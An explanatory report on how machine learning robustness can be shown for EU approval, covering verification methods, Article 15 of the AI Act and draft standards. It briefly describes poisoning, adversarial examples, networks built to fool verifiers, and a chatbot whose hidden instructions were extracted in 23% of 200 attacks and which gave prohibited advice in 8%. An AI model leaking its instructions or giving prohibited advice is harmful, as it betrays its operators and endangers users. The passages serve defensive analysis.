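# Proving that machine learning systems are robust enough for approval in Europe

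## What robustness means, how it is checked, and how Europe approves products

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep behaving as required when its inputs or operating conditions change in stated ways. The idea is old in engineering, but machine learning makes it harder to apply because a neural network learns its behaviour from training examples, and nobody has written down what it should do with an input unlike them. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that very accurate image networks can change their answer when someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have since built attacks, defences, test suites and tools for mathematical proof.

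Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust. High-risk systems are those in the classes that must meet the Act's safety requirements before anyone may sell or use them. The Act does not specify a test or a threshold for robustness. Legislators have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, and as of December 2026 several of the more detailed rules are still drafts. A manufacturer preparing for approval has to work out exactly what to claim and what evidence an assessor would accept for it.

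### What must stay constant, and against which changes

*Lost in Vagueness*, by Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), splits robustness into two questions, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". A traffic sign classifier shows why both need an answer. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara trained one for a yearly contest in which research groups run their proof tools on the same networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the classifier, which takes a photograph of 64 by 64 pixels and gives a score to each of 43 kinds of German road sign. The sign with the highest score is its answer, which is right for 96.45% of German test photographs.

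Robustness could mean that accuracy over a whole set of photographs stays nearly constant, falling by, say, no more than two points in fog. It could also mean that the answer on each single photograph stays the same. A network can meet the first definition but not the second, because some answers can flip from right to wrong while others flip from wrong to right. One might also care only about the confusions that hurt people, since mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit is worse than mistaking a limit of 70 for one of 80. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a video filter for children, where letting one harmful clip through is worse than hiding several harmless ones, so overall accuracy would be the wrong thing to hold constant.

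Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies and surveyed 128 practitioners for *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. They say a robustness claim should specify the system, the behaviour it must keep, the conditions, and the acceptance criterion (the limit at which a result stops being good enough). They add that evidence under one type of change does not establish robustness under every other type. For example, a classifier that copes with grainy photographs may still fail in fog.

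Adversarial examples are inputs altered on purpose, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, reproduce a dashboard photograph in which turning a single pixel green changes a network's answer from red light to green. They concede that this example is arguably artificial, but they also show a road sign on which someone had physically altered the digit 3. Average results hardly matter against an attacker, who looks for the worst input within reach. A claim of robustness to attack therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do.

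Noise, blur, fog, poor light and an ageing sensor are natural disturbances. Nobody chooses them to cause harm, so a tester can reasonably give common disturbances more weight than rare ones.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The sign classifier's accuracy drops from 96.45% on German photographs to 88.17% on uncorrupted Belgian ones and 81.50% on uncorrupted Chinese ones, even though Eraşcu and Postovan removed the sign types that do not occur in the German set. A smaller network by the same researchers scored slightly lower on German signs (95.28%) but higher on Chinese ones (83.90%), so accuracy on German signs did not predict which of the two networks would do better on Chinese signs.

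Tamponi and colleagues, like much of the literature, group disturbances and shift under "natural robustness", and a foggy November is clearly both. This report separates them for a practical reason, which is that a tester can add artificial fog to existing photographs, but someone has to collect the Chinese photographs.

Which changes matter depends on the use, and can differ even between closely related products. Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies of networks that detect disease in medical images. One group tested a network for kidney cancer in tissue slides against six kinds of adversarial attack. The other trained a network for tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Each group could call its network robust or fragile, but that result would not show how the network would perform on the other group's kind of test.

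The word "robustness" also has more than one meaning. According to *MLEAP Final Report*, a May 2024 study by Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues for the European aviation regulator EASA, the regulator uses "stability" when small changes in ordinary inputs cause only small changes in output, and "robustness" for adverse inputs. International standards use "robustness" for both. The overview that opens the ISO/IEC 24029 series defines it, in Tamponi and colleagues' paraphrase, as maintaining performance under any circumstances. Nobody can test every circumstance, so a claim that an assessor can check has to list the circumstances it covers.

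### Three families of checks

Both of these groups of authors sort the available checks into statistical, formal and empirical methods.

Statistical testing estimates a failure rate, with a confidence level, from a sample of test cases. A tester runs the sign classifier on several thousand foggy photographs, counts the errors and computes an upper limit for the true error rate. The TÜV AUSTRIA certification scheme includes a calculation of how large such a sample must be. The limit holds only for photographs that arise in the same way as the sample, so it does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker. It also gives little information about failures too rare to appear in the sample. Adding more cases helps only to a limited extent, because a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and no sample can cover more than a tiny fraction of their possible combinations.

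Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated region. For a classifier, the usual property is local robustness. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define a network as locally robust at an input x with correct class y if it gives class y to every input x′ within a set distance ε of x. In the sign example, distance normally means the largest change to any single pixel value. The reference to the correct class matters because a network that misreads a sign the same way under every change is stable but not useful.

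A proof of this kind covers every altered image in the region, including those an attacker would choose, which no amount of sampling can do. But it proves only a local property, which holds around one photograph and may not hold around another. According to Belkacem and colleagues, most robustness properties that anyone can prove with present technology are local, except in some cases where the network has very few inputs.

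Empirical methods depend at some point on human judgement. Engineers watch the system in a realistic setting, experts review its outputs afterwards and decide which were acceptable, or a laboratory runs it on a public benchmark. A field trial tests the camera, the mounting and the weather together. Belkacem and colleagues regard empirical methods as the most practical of the three but also the weakest, because an observer sees only the system's inputs and outputs. They would consider these methods for applications of low criticality.

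Deliberate search for adversarial examples fits awkwardly into this scheme. A successful search proves that the network can fail, because anyone can run it on the altered image and see the wrong answer, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that the network is robust. VNN-COMP includes a benchmark whose designers hid failures to make them hard to find with the standard search technique.

The results can be one-sided, as they were for the traffic sign networks. Eraşcu and Postovan posed 45 questions, covering three networks, three photographs each and five limits on the change to each pixel value (1, 3, 5, 10 or 15), with up to eight minutes of computing per question. The best tool found a counterexample in 36 cases, and no tool proved robustness in any. Even a network with 96% accuracy therefore had no proven robustness under the strictest of the three kinds of check. These are binarised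 networks, designed for small devices, in which most internal numbers can take only the values −1 and +1. Other kinds of image network do far better.

### A proof by interval bounds

The sign classifier is too large to verify by hand. A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output is enough to show the method:

    h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
    h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
    y  = 2·h1 − h2

The ReLU function, max(0, ·), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A positive y means "stop sign". For the input (1, 0.2), the hidden units are 0.8 and 0.2, and y is 1.4. Does y stay positive when each input can change by up to 0.1?

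Interval arithmetic replaces every number with a range and carries the ranges forward through the network. Here x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3. Their difference, x1 − x2, is smallest at 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and largest at 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0, so h1 lies between 0.6 and 1.0. In the same way, x1 + x2 − 1 lies between 0 and 0.4, and so does h2. The output y can therefore be no lower than 2·0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8 and no higher than 2·1.0 − 0 = 2.0. This proves, with a few arithmetic operations, that y is positive for all of the infinitely many inputs in the square.

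If the inputs can now move by 0.3, h1 ranges from 0.2 to 1.4. The sum x1 + x2 − 1 ranges from −0.4 to 0.8, so h2 ranges from 0 to 0.8. The bounds on y are therefore 2·0.2 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 2·1.4 − 0 = 2.8. Because this range includes negative values, the bounds don't prove that y stays positive. They don't disprove it either, since the true minimum of y is 0.2. The lower bound is too low because the method combines the smallest h1 with the largest h2. The smallest h1 occurs only at x1 = 0.7 and the largest h2 only at x1 = 1.3, so no single input produces both.

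| Allowed change to each input | Interval bounds on y | True range of y | Is y always positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 to 2.0 | 1.0 to 1.8 | Yes, and the bounds prove it |
| 0.3 | −0.4 to 2.8 | 0.2 to 2.6 | Yes, but the bounds do not prove it |
| 0.36 | −0.76 to 3.04 | −0.04 to 2.84 | No: the input (0.64, 0.56) gives −0.04 |

For an allowed change ε in this range, the true minimum output is 1.4 − 4ε, and the interval method's lower bound is 1.4 − 6ε. The output therefore stays positive for any change below 0.35, a limit that Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the maximal safe radius, but the interval method can prove this only for changes up to about 0.23.

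A verification method is sound if everything it declares proved is true. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, which means that it may end without an answer. Some other incomplete methods lose less information. The most common is bound propagation, which keeps a straight-line upper and lower limit for each unit in terms of the inputs, and so accounts for h1 and h2 depending on the same x1. In the example with a change of 0.3, it raises the lower bound from −0.4 to exactly 0, which is just short of proving that the output is positive.

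Complete methods split the region into cases and always reach an answer if they have enough time. In the example, h1 is positive throughout the region, so the only cases to check are h2 equal to zero and h2 above zero.

- If h2 is zero, then y = 2·h1, which is at least 0.4.
- If h2 is above zero, then y = 2(x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1) = x1 − 3·x2 + 1. This is smallest at x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.5, where it equals 0.2.

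Both cases give a positive output, which completes the proof and also yields the exact minimum.

One undecided unit made two cases, so two could make four and thirty could make more than a billion. This doubling is why computing time tends to grow so fast with the size of the network. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. The leading tools use branch and bound. They first try bounds that are quick to compute, split the problem only where those fail, and then try the quick bounds again on each part.

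Ladner and colleagues report a test of this on networks that researchers had trained specially to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University gave the contest's strongest tool 60,000 robustness questions, with up to 1,000 seconds for each, and it left 2,994 open. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with pixel changes of up to 2 on a scale of 255, it left 6.58% of questions open for a seven-layer network and 14.33% for a wider version. At changes of up to 8, width made no difference. Network size does not reliably predict how hard verification will be. The same tool proved all 18 properties posed for an image network with 138 million parameters, about eighty times as many as the sign classifier has. The amount of computation depends mainly on how many units the region leaves undecided, and a small region can leave few undecided even in a huge network.

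The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 contest gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer in the main track. The winner gave one, and an unfinished newcomer gave 955. Running the network on a false counterexample easily exposes the error, but it is harder to catch a tool that wrongly reports a property as proved. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output their proofs, which a much smaller and simpler program could then check.

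### How Europe approves products

Europe's system for approving products is older than any of this research. Legislators set general requirements for a product in law, and European standards bodies supply the technical detail in harmonised standards, which they write at the Commission's request. Using these standards is voluntary, but if the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. Without such a standard, the manufacturer has to argue from the wording of the law that the product complies.

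The next step is conformity assessment, the procedure that shows that a product meets its legal requirements. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Depending on the product, the provider either does the assessment itself or must go to a notified body. The provider then applies the CE marking and may sell the product. National market surveillance authorities can check it afterwards. In aviation, the sector regulator instead judges the evidence itself and publishes the methods it will accept, known as means of compliance.

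Most of these product laws share a template that dates from 2008. According to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, one act of that year set out reference provisions for the individual laws to share, including the rules for in-house and third-party assessment, and a second set the requirements for accreditation. In a resolution, the European Parliament (2025) credited this New Legislative Framework with making product law more consistent and efficient, but the Commission is revising it. Public consultation closed on 4 February 2026, and the European Commission (2026) expected to adopt a proposal in the third quarter of the year. CEN and CENELEC's *European Product Act* describes a package that would also revise the rules on standardisation and market surveillance. The procedure for approving AI products may therefore change at about the time the AI Act's high-risk duties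 begin to apply.

The main institutions are these:

- The European Commission proposes EU law, requests harmonised standards and cites the finished ones in the Official Journal.
- The Joint Research Centre is the Commission's scientific service and has advised on what standards for the AI Act should contain.
- CEN and CENELEC are European standards bodies, and their joint committee JTC 21 writes the standards for AI.
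- EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, certifies aircraft and is developing guidance for machine learning on board and on the ground.
- Notified bodies are independent organisations that member states designate to assess products under EU law.
- The TÜV organisations are inspection and certification companies with roots in Germany and Austria, and several of them act as notified bodies.
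- LNE is France's national laboratory for metrology and testing, and one of the three partners behind the *MLEAP Final Report*.
- University and industry laboratories build the proof tools and supply the test networks. The 2026 contest had entries from Munich, Aachen and Paris-Saclay, and networks from the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace.

### From a formula to a product

A certifier has to accept a product that people will use, but a proof concerns only a formula about a model. Cordeiro and colleagues break the gap between the two into steps. Suppose a tool has proved that changing the pixel values in a certain photograph of a stop sign by up to 3 each cannot change the sign classifier's answer. To conclude that a car will stop, someone must also show that this result, combined with the software that crops and scales the camera image, implies a fact about real signs. Someone must then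 show that this second fact, combined with the rest of the car's software, makes the car brake. Verification tools can be used to prove the first statement, but engineers have to establish the other two themselves.

The step from pixel values to real signs is part of what Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. For example, a limit of 3 on the change to each pixel does not describe what rain does to an image. Researchers have tried to state properties closer to real conditions, and one VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether a robot's vision network keeps its answer when the camera moves. The best tools proved this for 93 of the benchmark's 100 cases. However, the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree, far smaller than those of a robot's camera in use.

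A related problem is that nobody has a precise mathematical description of the inputs a system will receive. As Cordeiro and colleagues explain, verifiers usually check small regions around examples from the training data instead. The proofs don't cover inputs outside those regions, and a certifier has no formula for the share of real inputs that fall there.

A network verified as robust may still fail on the computer that runs it, because verification tools assume exact arithmetic, while real chips round. Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. In double precision with downward rounding, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such differences to build networks that detect the precision or the order of operations on the machine they run on and then give wrong outputs.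 Every verifier they tested could give a wrong result on such networks.

Their construction requires a malicious developer. If the provider is honest, rounding should matter mainly where the network's scores are nearly tied. Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, as a way to get proofs that hold for the deployed network. Broader differences between installations are harder to dismiss. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a measurement in which accuracy differed by 6% once the experimenters took the whole chain into account, including camera noise and image processing. A certifier who accepts a proof would want to know which hardware and software it holds for. Owotogbe and colleagues add that evidence goes out of date when the model, the data or the conditions of use change after the sale.

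Even if all of that were in order, European law does not specify how to judge this form of evidence. The narrower of the two CIFAR-10 networks that Kaulen trained for pixel changes of up to 2 classifies 83.54% of its test images correctly, and for 66.04% the tool could also prove that no such change alters the correct answer. An assessor can check both figures, but Article 15 contains no number to compare them with.

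## The legal requirement: Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15, adopted in 2024, has five short paragraphs, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page gives in full. The Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed many other parts of the Act in July 2026 but not the wording of Article 15.

### The five paragraphs

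Under paragraph 1, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle, so the duty continues after the sale. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes an advisory chatbot that looks up its answers in a collection of 84,000 documents. Its operators rebuilt the collection three times in six weeks, and the rate of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification", and Paul and Nandy think that rebuilding the collection does not count as one, because the model itself stays the same. On that reading, a system can gradually stop meeting the requirements of paragraph 1 without anyone having to assess it again.

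Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking authorities, such as LNE, to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The obligation is weak, since the Commission need only do this "as appropriate" and has no deadline. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Act also does not specify what an appropriate benchmark would be or who should create and maintain it.

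Paragraph 3, the most concrete, requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions for use. For the traffic sign classifier, the metric could be the share of German test photographs classified correctly. The paragraph does not mention robustness, but Article 13, on transparency, requires the instructions to cover the level of robustness that the provider has tested and that users can expect. Neither article prescribes a unit for measuring robustness.

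Paragraph 4 contains the main rule on robustness (Tamponi and colleagues cite it as paragraph 3). High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings, particularly those that come from people or other systems. Examples would include fog, a failing sensor and a clerk typing a date in the wrong format.

The same paragraph allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so the requirement applies to the whole system and not just the neural network inside it. A developer could in principle make up for a fragile sign classifier with a second camera, a digital map of speed limits, or a rule that hands control to a person when these sources disagree. The paragraph does not require a proof about the network, and such a proof would not be enough on its own to establish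 compliance.

Paragraph 4 ends with a rule for systems that keep learning after the sale. Their developers must eliminate the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. For example, a sign classifier might add the photographs it has labelled to its own training data. If it misreads a type of Belgian sign, it will store the wrong label and learn from it, making the error harder to remove.

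Paragraph 5 requires systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. It lists data poisoning (tampering with the training data), model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Providers must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to these attacks, so either a filter that catches manipulated images or a network that classifies them correctly could count.

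The AI Act thus places adversarial examples under cybersecurity and fog under robustness, while most researchers call both robustness. The difference matters in practice because of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital components. Under a paragraph that the Omnibus added to Article 42, a high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but only to the extent that the provider's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers those requirements. The duties on robustness and accuracy still apply, according to a recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. A provider could therefore use this rule for a sticker put on a sign to fool the classifier, but would still have to meet the robustness requirement for fog.

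### What the article leaves open

A provider who wants to test against Article 15 must first make three choices, one of which is what disturbances to test. The Article refers to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" but gives no range for them, such as how thick the fog may be or how many pixels an attacker may change. The Act addresses this indirectly in Article 9, which requires the provider to identify and evaluate foreseeable risks. In practice the provider writes the list of disturbances, and an assessor, if there is one, can object that something is missing.

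The provider also has to choose a metric, such as accuracy in fog or the share of photographs with a proven answer.

Article 15 sets no numerical threshold for robustness. Its five paragraphs use the word "appropriate" six times. "As resilient as possible" can't mean the greatest robustness that anyone could build, although it looks stricter than "appropriate". Training a network to resist small changes often makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs, and paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of both. Someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and the article provides no rule for that decision.

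Article 15 is worded this way partly because it grew out of ethical principles. In 2019 the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published guidelines that defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The group listed resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy and reliability under technical robustness and safety. Most of these, including fallback plans, reappear in Article 15. The guidelines were voluntary and covered every kind of AI, so they did not need thresholds. In 2020 the Joint Research Centre published a report on robustness and explainability that recommended standardised methods for assessing how robust a model is. Legislators made robustness a legal duty before such methods were available, which they implicitly acknowledged in paragraph 2.

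### Who checks compliance

The Act uses two lists to define high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Annex I lists EU product laws. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo third-party assessment. Products covered by Section A of Annex I must meet Article 15 directly, while those covered by Section B follow the rules of their own sector.

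| Type of system | Who assesses it | When Article 15 starts to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 (for example recruitment, credit scoring, road traffic control) | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics) | The provider or a notified body, depending on the use of standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, Section A (for example medical devices, toys, lifts) | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
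| Annex I, Section B (for example aircraft, cars, trains, machinery) | The sector's own authorities or assessors | Not directly |

For most uses in Annex III, no outsider looks at the robustness evidence before the system goes on sale. Instead, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation to see whether the system complies, and verifies that the development process and the plans for monitoring after the sale match that documentation. The procedure requires no new tests. A market surveillance authority can still examine the file later.

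Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, face stricter rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers may assess these systems in-house only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where available, common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can issue. Otherwise, they must involve a notified body. If the police or the immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

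The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the notified body's procedure. The body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. It can ask for further tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can also get access to the training and test data, but it can demand the trained model and its parameters only when all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. This could hinder formal verification, because proof tools need the parameters, so a notified body that wanted to repeat a provider's proof would usually depend on the provider's cooperation.

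For products in Section A, the assessor checks compliance with Article 15 as part of the product's existing procedure. The Omnibus allows notified bodies from these sectors to assess AI under their existing notification if certain aspects of their competence have been checked. However, these bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Some product laws let manufacturers skip outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. Manufacturers of high-risk AI products keep this option only if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for such systems.

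Article 15 may also apply only in part to some of these products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where a product law already gives equivalent protection, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not apply.

Section B includes the approval rules for road vehicles, so Article 15 would not apply directly to the sign classifier if a manufacturer built it into a car as a safety component. If a road authority used the same network as a safety component in managing traffic, the network could fall under point 2 of Annex III, and its provider would then assess it in-house.

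Aviation is also in Section B. Article 108 of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) amends the EU's main aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. The original amendment did not cover several of the powers under which the Commission makes such rules, and the Omnibus added the same instruction to seven more articles. All of this has applied since 27 July 2026. But taking a requirement into account is a weaker obligation than applying it, and the recitals add that the Commission should respect the technical specifics of aviation and not interfere with its existing authorities and procedures. The rules that EASA is drafting will therefore determine what an aircraft manufacturer has to show.

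The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards or common specifications for AI, manufacturers can rely on those for the AI Act. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. The European Defence Agency published a white paper on trustworthy AI for these systems in 2025.

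### Dates and fines

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, they were delayed because technical standards and guidance were late and the national authorities that should enforce the rules were set up late.

Providers can avoid the duties for longer by selling a system before the starting date, because the Act then applies only if the system's design later changes significantly. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, selling a single unit is enough to qualify for this exemption. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a recruitment system on 1 December 2027 can go on selling identical units without any robustness evidence under Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives providers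 a reason not to improve an old model, since retraining it to cope better with unusual inputs could count as a significant change and make all the duties apply.

A provider that breaches its obligations, including Article 15, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties*. For prohibited uses of AI, the limits in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* are €35 million and 7%. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", the next size up. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would risk at most €3 million for breaching Article 15, rather than €15 million. An authority would still have to show that the system's robustness was not "appropriate", which is hard without an agreed measure.

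### Is the requirement too vague?

Tamponi and colleagues argued in November 2025 that Article 15 sets general objectives without the parameters, metrics or acceptance limits that a provider would need to meet them. They expect this to lead to arbitrary choices and possibly "superficial compliance". For example, the developer of the kidney cancer network, one of the two medical networks they compare, could test it on slides from another hospital, leave out adversarial attacks and report that it is robust. Article 15 would give an assessor little basis for rejecting that choice, except by arguing that attacks were a foreseeable risk.

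The usual reply is that a law for all sectors has to leave such detail to standards. Article 15 applies to both recruitment software and software that analyses X-rays, and no single threshold would make sense for both. Laws are also slow to change. Even the Omnibus, which legislators treated as urgent, took from November 2025 to July 2026. Tamponi and colleagues accept that general wording suits such a law, and they propose putting the detail into layers of general and sector-specific standards.

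The reply is convincing about numbers but less so about everything else. Paragraph 3 requires providers in every sector to declare an accuracy metric but does not specify which one. Legislators could have done the same for robustness by requiring each provider to state the disturbances it tested, their range, the metric and the limit it set. Article 13 partly does this, but a provider could probably satisfy it with a sentence or two. The reply also assumes that standards will be ready when the duties begin, but legislators have already had to postpone the duties once because the standards were not ready.

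### A formula for an appropriate level

Paul and Nandy propose a way to turn "appropriate" into a number that an assessor can check. They developed it for generative AI, where outputs are open-ended and even accuracy is hard to define, but the formula works for any system with a measurable pass rate:

    threshold = max(floor, claimed level − tolerance)

The claimed level is the robustness that the provider states in its technical documentation. The tolerance is the largest drop from that level that the provider declares acceptable. The floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. A system passes if its measured rate is at least the threshold.

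Suppose the floor is 0.80, the provider claims 0.92 and the tolerance is 0.05. The claim minus the tolerance is 0.87, which is above the floor, so the threshold is 0.87. A system that passes 90% of its tests is acceptable, but one that passes 85% is not, even though 85% is above the floor. If the provider had claimed only 0.83, the claim minus the tolerance would be 0.78, so the threshold would be the floor of 0.80.

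The main advantage is that the provider must record all three inputs and their sources. An assessor can then dispute a particular number, for instance by asking why a drop of five points is tolerable. Paul and Nandy built the check into software that automatically runs 43 checks, covering several articles of the Act, before each release. On the advisory chatbot, the software found the same eight problems as a manual audit by lawyers and engineers, in 18 hours of work instead of 72. Paul and Nandy tried it on only two systems, and the problems were breaches of the Act under their own interpretation.

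The formula does not specify how to set the floor. Until a standard sets one, Paul and Nandy rely on expert judgement, so the most important number is still open to argument. Their own results show that the choice can change the outcome. Of 200 attacks on the chatbot, 23% extracted its hidden instructions and 8% got it to give prohibited advice. If the pass rate is the share of attacks that fail, these figures correspond to pass rates of 0.77 and 0.92. With a threshold of 0.87, the chatbot would fail on the first and pass on the second. Paul and Nandy counted both as failures, which implies a threshold above 0.92 for prohibited advice.

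Under this formula, a provider can also lower its threshold by claiming a lower score. With the same floor and tolerance, a provider that claims 0.85 has to reach only 0.80, while one that claims 0.92 has to reach 0.87. If both systems score 0.84, the first passes and the second fails. A larger declared tolerance has the same effect. With a tolerance of 0.12, the threshold for a claim of 0.92 falls to the floor of 0.80.

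Another gap is that the formula compares only the measured rate with the threshold and ignores sampling error. If a system withstands 180 of 200 attacks, its measured rate is 0.90, but a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is above about 0.86. The system would pass a threshold of 0.87 even though its true rate may be lower. A provider with a small test set could therefore pass by luck.

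Above all, someone still has to decide which tests to run and what counts as passing. A set of easy attacks produces a high rate, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that testing requires expertise in the field and that the result depends on the quality of the set. The type of evidence also changes the rate. A verification tool can leave some images undecided, as it did with the CIFAR-10 networks. A test by attack counts such an image as a pass if the attack finds nothing, but a certifier who accepts only proofs would count it as a failure. The same network could therefore meet a given threshold in one assessment and miss it in another.

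## The standards meant to say how robustness is shown

Article 15 of the AI Act leaves tests and limits to harmonised standards, which the Commission requested before legislators had finished the Act. It sent CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In 2025 the Commission replaced this request, numbered M/593, with a version that fits the final Act. CEN and CENELEC treat the new version as an amendment and call it M/613.

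### What the Commission asked for

The order covers ten subjects. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are three separate subjects, and the European Commission lists the other seven as risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, quality management and conformity assessment.

According to Tamponi and colleagues, M/593 calls for concrete, verifiable technical specifications for design, development, validation and testing. They must reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art, and should address risks common to all AI systems and, where relevant, particular fields of use. Since no standard can foresee every use, the Commission asked for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on applying them, so that each provider can choose what suits its system.

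For the traffic sign classifier, the options might include a sampling test on foggy photographs with a stated confidence level, a proof of local robustness around a fixed set of photographs, and a search for adversarial examples with a stated number of attempts. The standard would have to specify when each is enough. An instruction to run "suitable robustness tests" would be too vague, because two assessors could disagree about whether a provider had followed it.

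The European Commission will use a checklist to decide whether to cite a finished standard in the Official Journal. It described some of the checklist's criteria in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A standard's wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests must be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Its requirements should concern the product and its design, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

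JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC founded in June 2021, has to write standards that pass this check. Its experts join through their national standards bodies. Seven Commission officials observe the work and advise on the law, but they have no vote and do not draft. In February 2025, about a dozen officials went through all the drafts with the checklist. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fit together.

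The committee can't always save time by adopting an international standard. The Commission prefers international standards where they fit the Act, but it rejected ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, as a basis for the quality management duty in Article 17. It found that "risk" has a fundamentally different meaning in the standard than in the Act.

### Two drafts and several missed dates

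The robustness standard is prEN 18229-2, where "pr" marks a draft. It is the second part of a "trustworthiness framework" and also covers accuracy. Serbia's standards institute plans to adopt it unchanged and gives the scope in its catalogue entry, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025). The framework is meant to contain terms, concepts, "high-level horizontal requirements", guidance, and a method for adapting these to particular users, fields or applications. "Horizontal" means that the requirements apply across all sectors. The scope does not mention a numerical limit for robustness, and high-level requirements seem unlikely to include one. Whether a maker of X-ray software is led to a definite test or has to choose its own therefore depends largely on the method of adaptation.

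The Serbian entry lists a comment period that closed on 6 January 2026 (stage 20.60) and gives 5 May 2026 as the date for stage 30.99. Both stages come before the public enquiry, when national bodies and other interested parties comment on a complete text. Public catalogues still list prEN 18229-2 as a draft, so it gives providers no presumption of conformity.

More is public about prEN 18282, on cybersecurity. JTC 21 wrote it to support paragraph 5 of Article 15, which covers adversarial examples and other attacks. Under the May 2026 text, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the provider describes the system's circumstances, identifies its vulnerabilities and the threats to it, decides which risks matter, chooses measures and tests them, in that order. For most types of attack, the draft groups the measures under five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. For adversarial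 testing, the provider identifies the relevant attacks, designs and runs the tests, and states what it assumes the attacker knows, which means it needs a threat model.

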